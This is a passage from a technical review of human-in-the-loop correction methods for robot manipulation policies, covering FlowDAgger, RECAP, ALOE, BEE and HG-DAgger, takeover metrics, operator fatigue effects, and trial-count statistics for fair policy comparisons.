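Unweighted corrections were no better than ordinary demonstrations. A correction took about 3 seconds and a demonstration about 10, so equal numbers of recordings gave the corrections much less influence. By the third round, corrections made up a little under a quarter of the recorded time. Giving them half of the total weight made each correction step count about three times as much as a demonstration step. The gain on the plush toy is large for a modest change, so the experiment needs repeating, but the result supports the earlier advice to raise the share of corrections when they are scarce.

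### Steering a frozen model

FlowDAgger (Murray et al.) leaves the weights of the VLA policy unchanged and trains a small network to choose the policy's starting noise, which would otherwise be drawn at random. This works because the starting noise determines the action chunk for a given observation.

The operator supplies actions, not noise, so the software has to work backwards from each correction to the noise that would have produced it. The policy changes its noise in steps of the form

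xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ)

where v is the direction given by the network, which also depends on the observation and the step. To reverse a step, the software has to find xₖ from xₖ₊₁, but v depends on the unknown xₖ. It therefore guesses xₖ, calculates xₖ₊₁ − Δt · v(xₖ), and uses the result as the next guess.

Suppose Δt is 0.1 and v(x) is −5x, so each step halves x. If the step ended at 0.5, it must have started at 1. Starting from a guess of 0.5, the repeated calculation gives 0.75, 0.875, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98. FlowDAgger repeats the calculation five times per step, because stopping after one would leave a large error. On a simulated assembly task, noise calculated with a single backward pass lowered success from 64% to 59%, while the repeated calculation raised it to 87%.

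The small network then learns to predict the right noise from the observation. Each training batch is half corrections and half the robot's own successful rollouts, so that the network also preserves behavior that already works.

Murray and colleagues compared several ways of adapting π0.5 on 12 simulated tasks, with 50 additional episodes for each method. They also tested each method for forgetting after training on the hammer task.

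| Method | What it changes | Average success on 12 tasks | Hammer task | Five other tasks after hammer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 53% | 40% | 96% |
| Demonstrations | All the weights | 71% | 80% | 2% |
| Corrections | A compact set of added weights | 68% | 68% | 30% |
| Corrections | A small network that adjusts the actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| FlowDAgger | A small network that chooses the noise | 78% | 84% | 88% |

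The three correction methods used the same kind of human-gated data, so the differences between them come mostly from how they used it. FlowDAgger did best on average and forgot least, but it still reduced success on a pushing task from 96% to 56%. A team could avoid this by switching off the small network for other tasks, which restores the original policy exactly.

On eight real tasks with 5 to 20 correction episodes each, FlowDAgger raised average success from 48% to 77%, compared with 65% for fine-tuning on demonstrations. The largest gain was in packing a toolbox, from 13% to 80% with ten episodes. The real-robot tests didn't include plain imitation of corrections, so FlowDAgger was compared with it only in simulation.

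FlowDAgger can only select actions that the original policy can produce. If no starting noise leads to the movement the operator demonstrated, FlowDAgger finds the closest movement it can, and the team may have to retrain the policy.

### Feeding takeovers to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to get good outcomes, so it can also use what the robot did when nobody was correcting it. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a procedure from the company Physical Intelligence that combines reinforcement learning with human-gated takeovers.

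1. Run the policy, with takeovers if needed, and label each episode as a success or failure.
2. Train a value function on all the data to predict how long the robot still needs to finish the task.
3. Use the value function to judge whether each recorded action chunk went better than expected.
4. Train the policy on everything, with this judgment as an extra input. When the robot runs, set the input to "better than expected".

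Step 3 calculates a score called the advantage. Each time step subtracts one point, so a state from which the robot needs 100 more steps has a value of −100. If 50 steps later it needs only 30 more, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so it saved 20 steps. If it still needs 90, the advantage is −40. CFG-DAgger labels actions similarly, but each label comes directly from the operator's decision to replace the action.

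Human corrections can bypass this score. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), about humanoid robots in shops, labels every human correction as good regardless of its advantage, and so does Meituan's version. This prevents an inaccurate value function from marking useful recoveries as bad. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that about 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal, so the rule may also label bad corrections as good.

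Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Their robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These results are for the whole system, so they don't separate the effect of the takeovers from that of autonomous practice.

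#### ALOE: judging individual actions

RECAP learns its value function from recorded outcomes, which come from old policies, the current policy and humans. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALOE* that this mixture can mislead training. For example, if earlier policies usually failed after dropping a sock but the current one has learned to pick it up, the old failures make a dropped sock look worse than it now is.

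ALOE instead estimates the value of taking a particular action chunk and then continuing with the current policy. It trains two value models and uses the lower estimate, which makes the values more conservative for unfamiliar actions. It then trains the policy to imitate all the recorded actions, weighting each by e^(A/0.5), where A is the action's advantage. An action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with −0.5 gets 0.37. The software limits the weights so that no single example dominates.

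Yang and colleagues tested ALOE on four real tasks, starting every method from the same pretrained policy. Their DAgger baseline imitates successful recordings, and AWR weights the data much as ALOE does, but with a simpler value function. The table shows success in 60 trials per task.

| Task | DAgger | AWR | RECAP | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 43% | 65% | Not tested | 80% |
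| Folding laundry | 43% | 52% | Not tested | 59% |
| Sorting products | 82% | 80% | Not tested | 87% |
| Packing phone accessories | 55% | 80% | 70% | 95% |

ALOE's advantage was large when a small positioning error could ruin the task, as in both packing tasks. In sorting, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. DAgger's result for packing a phone may also be low by chance, since it had reached 55% one round earlier.

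Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve on imitation. When the robot had to sort objects that were not in its training data, DAgger succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 39% for AWR and 69% for ALOE, which both use reinforcement learning. A policy trained with a poor value function can do worse than one that only imitates.

#### BEE: using corrections as limits

Like FlowDAgger, BEE leaves the VLA policy unchanged. It trains a small network that adjusts the policy's actions to get more reward, and uses human corrections to limit those adjustments.

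A separate model predicts how a human would correct the proposed action and how much such corrections usually vary. For an action with D components, the penalty for departing from the predicted correction is

ρ = (1/D) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where aᵢ is a component of the chosen action, hᵢ the same component of the predicted correction, and σᵢ the typical variation between corrections. Suppose operators' corrections vary by 1 degree at one joint and 3 degrees at another. A deviation of 3 degrees then contributes 9 times as much to the penalty at the first joint as at the second. BEE stays close to the human where humans are consistent and explores more where they aren't. In their phone-charging data, Zhao and colleagues did find that corrections varied about three times as much at some joints as at others.

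With 90 episodes per task, BEE raised success from 0% to 85% at hanging snacks, from 37% to 90% at aligning cloth and from 90% to 100% at charging the phone. The cloth and phone figures cover only the final, most precise part of each task.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the policy with DAgger on the phone charger task, using the same total number of episodes, and success fell from 90% to 63%. They conclude that imitating the operator's inconsistent corrections damaged a policy that was already good. In describing the DAgger baseline, they don't say whether the original demonstrations stayed in the training data, so forgetting could also explain the drop. Either way, a team should keep the old policy until the corrected one has passed its tests.

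### When plain HG-DAgger is enough

Plain HG-DAgger is a good first choice if the policy fails often and the operator can do the task reliably. Takeovers then provide many examples of behavior the policy needs to learn. Meituan's garment folding fits this description. In Yang and colleagues' sorting task, imitation did almost as well as reinforcement learning without a value function. The team should keep the demonstrations in the training data and give short corrections enough weight.

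The case for using the robot's own actions gets stronger as the policy improves. In Yang and colleagues' accessory-packing task, humans supplied 81% of the recorded steps at first and only 6% by the end. A method that keeps only the takeovers uses very little of the later data. Training on autonomous successes can help preserve behavior that already works, and some of those successes may be faster than anything the operator demonstrated.

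Failures are useful mainly for comparison with successes, because a policy that imitates failures learns to fail. Meituan used failed attempts to train RECAP's value function but got better results when it left them out of the policy's training. CFG-DAgger can train its policy on failures because it labels them as behaviour to avoid. Such methods are most promising for precise tasks, where a good and a bad attempt may differ by only a few millimetres.

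The gain of the more complex methods over HG-DAgger itself is harder to estimate, because the baselines called DAgger differ. Meituan's imitates demonstrations and human takeovers, as the original HG-DAgger did. Yang and colleagues' uses successful recordings in general, and Murray and colleagues' trains only a compact set of added weights. In every case, the team that proposed the new method also ran the comparison. These matched tests are still better evidence than the results of DeMaVLA or RECAP as whole systems, but none gives a general figure for the improvement.

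If a team logs whole HG-DAgger rollouts and marks each as a success or failure, it can later use the same recordings to try reinforcement learning or steering a frozen model, so it doesn't have to choose between them before collecting data. Rollback has to be done during collection, because the operator must rewind the robot and redo the part that went wrong while the scene can still be restored.

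## Judging whether it worked

After a few rounds of HG-DAgger, a team needs to know whether the policy improved and whether the improvement was worth the operator's time. Takeover logs alone aren't enough to judge either, because they depend on the operator's behaviour as well as the policy's.

### Four measures

For each time step t of an episode with T steps, let hₜ be 1 if the human has control and 0 if the policy does. The example values come from an invented round of 20 one-minute episodes. The policy completes 12 of them alone, and the human takes over 12 times in the other eight, for 10 seconds each time.

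| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success without any takeover | S = successful episodes with no takeover / all episodes | 60% |
| Takeovers per episode | K = h₁ + Σ (1 − hₜ₋₁) · hₜ for t = 2 to T, averaged over episodes | 0.6 |
| Share of time under human control | F = Σ hₜ / T | 10% |
| Human work per point of improvement | W = H / (S_after − S_before) | 0.1 hours |

In a test without human help, S is the ordinary success rate. S can be lower during data collection, because the operator may step into an episode that would have succeeded anyway, so W should use tests without help. If the round took 1.5 hours and success in such tests rose from 65% to 80%, each percentage point took 0.1 hours, or six minutes. H has to include the time spent on watching, resetting the scene and failed attempts.

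The share of time under human control also depends on how a team averages it across episodes. Suppose a human controls half of a 20-second episode and none of a 180-second one. The average of the two shares is 25%, but the human controlled only 5% of the total time.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a related measure, return on human effort. *IIFL* (2023) defines it as the average performance of a robot fleet relative to the human effort required. This is useful for deciding which robots people should help, but a policy that was already good gets a high score even if it learned nothing from the corrections.

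### Why takeovers can fall without a better policy

The number of takeovers is roughly

errors × share of errors the operator acts on + unnecessary takeovers

Suppose a policy makes one serious error in 40 of 100 episodes. An attentive operator catches 36 of these errors and a tired one catches 24. With the tired operator, takeovers fall by a third and uncorrected errors rise from 4 to 16, although the policy hasn't changed.

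If the operator takes over less often but the policy's success rate doesn't rise in unassisted tests, run from the same saved starting positions each round, the operator's behavior has probably changed.

One possible change is that the operator comes to trust the robot more. The model in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) predicts that people intervene less as their trust grows, and that the intervention rate falls fastest for the riskiest objects. To check for this, the team can rerun an early policy without telling the operator. If the operator takes over from it less often than in the first round, they have become more tolerant.

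A second operator who hasn't watched the policy improve can provide another check. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues showed all their participants the same recorded robot runs, so any difference in timing came from the people. A team can likewise ask both operators to mark where they would step in on recordings from the first and last rounds. The second operator may be more cautious by habit, so a gap between their marks is more useful as a sign if it grows from the first round to the last.

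Tiredness is simpler to check for. HG-DAgger keeps the policy fixed within a round, so a change in the policy can't explain why an operator takes over less often late in a session than early on. The team should shuffle the starting positions so that the later ones aren't easier. According to *Underload on the Road*, a review of attention in partly automated driving, people get worse at detecting rare events mainly during the first 15 minutes. The decline is more likely when events are rare and the task demands little, so operators are more likely to miss errors as the policy improves.

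An operator may also react more slowly. The team can measure this by repeating the reaction test with scripted errors and by counting failures that happened before anyone took over. Longer takeovers are another warning sign, because an operator who takes over late usually has more to correct.

### I3L: fewer takeovers and better tests

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, give one of the fullest accounts of takeovers over several rounds. They ran HG-DAgger on eight tasks, six of them with real robots. In four of those six, a two-armed robot on wheels did household jobs such as putting books in a basket or preparing breakfast. The operator took control of the robot's arms, torso and base together by touching the grip of a motorized leader arm.

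The takeover count leaves out takeovers shorter than 15 frames, or half a second. On the wheeled robot, the human keeps control for 0.3 seconds after letting go, so a brief loss of grip doesn't start a new takeover. Another team could get a different count from the same session by changing these settings.

From the first round to the fourth, takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, the share of time under human control by 69.5% and the total takeover time per episode by 72.0%. Takeover time fell more than the number of takeovers, so the average takeover became about a quarter shorter. A slower operator would probably have made the average takeover longer.

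The tests without human help confirm that the policies improved. Ai and colleagues compared 100 episodes containing corrections, collected over four rounds, to 100 extra full demonstrations.

| Data added to the starting policy | Average success on eight tasks | Successes on the six real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 28 of 150 |
| 100 full demonstrations | 58.3% | 95 of 150 |
| 100 episodes with corrections | 93.9% | 142 of 150 |

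Corrections did better on every task, and the difference on the real robots is far too large to be explained by chance in testing. But the two groups had equal numbers of episodes, and may not have required equal human work. If a human controls a tenth of an 83-second episode, the takeover measure counts about 8 seconds, although the operator was busy for at least 83 seconds. Ai and colleagues didn't measure total operator time and leave this to future work.

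#### Three operators, one starting policy

Ai and colleagues also had three people correct a robot arm as it hung mugs on a rack. Two had operated robots before and one was a novice. Each started with the same policy and trained a separate copy on their own corrections, over three rounds of 25 episodes.

In the first round, the three operators controlled the robot for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. The policy was identical, so the differences must come from the operators or from chance variation between episodes. Over all three rounds, the shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. If the rounds were about equally long, the shares for the second and third rounds averaged roughly 10%, 13% and 14%, so the operator who intervened most in the first round then intervened slightly less than one of the others.

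All three shares fell, which is encouraging, but Ai and colleagues leave out failed attempts. They also don't report how well the three final policies worked without help, so we can't tell from the study whose corrections were best.

### How the budget changes the ranking

*SteerUMI* compares HG-DAgger with a way of collecting corrections without a robot. A person does the task with two handheld grippers that carry cameras like the robot's, while the policy uses the same images to predict what it would do. If the person's movement differs too much from ten predicted paths, the software marks that moment and keeps the rest of the recording for training. A headset shows the predicted paths so the person can stay close to them where they look right.

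Both methods trained on 100 episodes per round for a cube-stacking task. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give credit for partly completed attempts. HG-DAgger scored higher after one round (0.84 against 0.66) and still slightly higher after three (0.88 against 0.85).

Each HG-DAgger round took about 150 minutes with one robot, while each SteerUMI round took about 100 minutes with one set of handheld grippers. That left time for a fourth SteerUMI round, which raised its score to 0.94. Including setup, SteerUMI's four rounds took about 410 minutes and HG-DAgger's three took 460.

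A team with a full day would have done better with SteerUMI, but a team with only an afternoon would have done better with HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger's policy reached a score of 0.84 in 150 minutes, while SteerUMI's scored 0.74 after two rounds, or about 200 minutes.

The time needed for further improvement explains the change. HG-DAgger's second and third rounds took 300 minutes and added 4 points, or 75 minutes per point. SteerUMI's fourth round started from almost the same score and added 9 points in 100 minutes, or 11 minutes per point. These ratios are sensitive to small changes in the final score. If HG-DAgger had finished at 0.92 instead of 0.88, its time per point would have halved. The comparison also covers only one task.

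The score also gives partial credit, so a cube placed on the target earns 0.8 even if the arm doesn't then move away. In another test on this task, a SteerUMI policy scored 0.85 but completed the whole task only 55% of the time. Teams should therefore report success rates alongside progress scores.

#### HIL-UMI

In *HIL-UMI*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also collect corrections with a handheld gripper and compare the human's movement with the policy's predictions. They tested their method against HG-DAgger on a task where a robot puts pens and toys into drawers. Both methods had the same number of recorded frames per round, and HIL-UMI scored higher after every round. Its final lead was about 5 points out of 100.

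HIL-UMI's advantage in collection time is much clearer. It needed 73 milliseconds per recorded frame, while HG-DAgger needed 413. At those rates, one round's budget of 12,000 frames takes about 15 minutes with HIL-UMI and 83 with HG-DAgger. HIL-UMI also records a second, equally large set of data for a model that rates how much each action helps. If the 12,000 frames don't include that set, HIL-UMI's total is closer to 30 minutes, still much less than HG-DAgger's.

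The 5-point lead is weak evidence. Each policy had ten trials of ten steps, with each step worth 10 points. If the robot fails to open the first drawer in a single trial, it also can't put away the three pens or close the drawer. That takes 50 points off the trial's score and 5 points off the average, which is the whole lead. HIL-UMI also trains its policy to favour the actions that its model rates highly, so even a reliable lead wouldn't show that handheld corrections are better data.

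### How many trials are enough?

The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that papers on robot hands typically use 10 to 20 real trials per condition and give no confidence intervals. Even 25 trials can be too few to show whether a large difference is real. For example, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues report that HG-DAgger succeeded in 12 of 25 towel-folding trials and PHIL in 17 of 25. These trials were part of PHIL's main comparison, in which the methods differed in both the corrections and the training.

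The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true success rates for a small number of trials. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes this gives about 30% to 67%, and for 17 about 48% to 83%. Overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference could be chance, but here it could be, because if both policies really succeeded 58% of the time, a gap of five or more successes would still appear in about one comparison in five. These trials are too few to show which policy folds towels better, just as the one kilometre of driving in Kelly and colleagues' test was too little to rank HG-DAgger above DAgger.

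A team needs about 93 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce this number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a figure of 57 matched pairs, or 114 trials in total instead of 186.

How much pairing saves depends on how often the two policies get different results from the same start. The figure of 57 assumes that the new policy alone succeeds from 25% of the starts and the old policy alone from 5%. If the starting position didn't affect success, the two policies' results would differ about half the time, and pairing would save nothing.

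#### Stopping early

It is tempting to keep testing until the new policy is ahead and then stop, but with an ordinary statistical test this produces too many false discoveries. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a test that allows early stopping. It starts with an evidence score X of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

X_new = X · (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀))

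Here r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies, each scored from 0 to 1. The factor ξ, also between 0 and 1, may depend on earlier pairs but not on the current one. If X reaches 20, the team can conclude that the new policy is better, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

With ξ at 0.5, for example, X grows by half whenever only the new policy succeeds and halves whenever only the old one does. Eight wins without a loss bring it to 25.6, so the team can stop. The method also counts partial credit, so a pair of failed trials can still provide evidence if one robot got further. In tests on existing robot data, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number of trials. *AnyRank* (2026) describes a related method for comparing several policies, which gives more trials to the policies that are hardest to rank.

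#### What more trials can't fix

Running more test trials reduces the random error in a policy's measured success rate, but not the variation that comes from training. In one of Ai and colleagues' simulated tasks, SIRIUS, a method that gives corrections extra weight, succeeded 78.8% of the time after two rounds, 37.6% after three and 78.8% after four. Each figure comes from five batches of 50 tests. All five batches in the third round scored 46% or less, so the drop came from the data or the training.

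A faulty batch of tests can also mislead. On a task with a fridge and a radio, four rounds of HG-DAgger gave 90.0% success, and one large round with the same number of episodes gave 80.0%. But the policy from the large round scored 54% in one batch and 82% to 90% in the other four. The three other training methods in the single-round comparison also did worst in that batch, which suggests a problem with the test. Excluding that batch shrinks the gap from 10 points to 3.5.

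Choosing the best version of a policy after testing adds a further bias. *SuperSuit* (2026) tests three saved versions of each policy 20 times each and reports the best result, but warns that this raises the published success rates. If all three versions had a true success rate of 50%, the best score would average close to 60%.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. **Use the same starting policy.** Keep the training method the same too, unless the comparison is about training.
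2. **Give each method equal human time.** Count watching, resets and discarded attempts. Report results by round as well, since the ranking may differ.
3. **Use the same operators for every method.** Vary the order in which they use the methods.
4. **Include a baseline with the same number of extra full demonstrations.** In Ai and colleagues' study, extra demonstrations alone raised average success by 33 points. Without this baseline, corrections would have received credit for that gain too. If the demonstrations took less time to collect, add a second baseline with equal hours.
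5. **Fix the rules before testing.** Decide what counts as success, which saved version of the policy to test and when to stop.
6. **Run enough trials without human help.** Start both policies from the same positions in random order, and don't tell the person who scores the trials which policy is running.
7. **Repeat the training.** If a second run with new corrections reverses the ranking, more tests of the first pair of policies won't settle which method is better.
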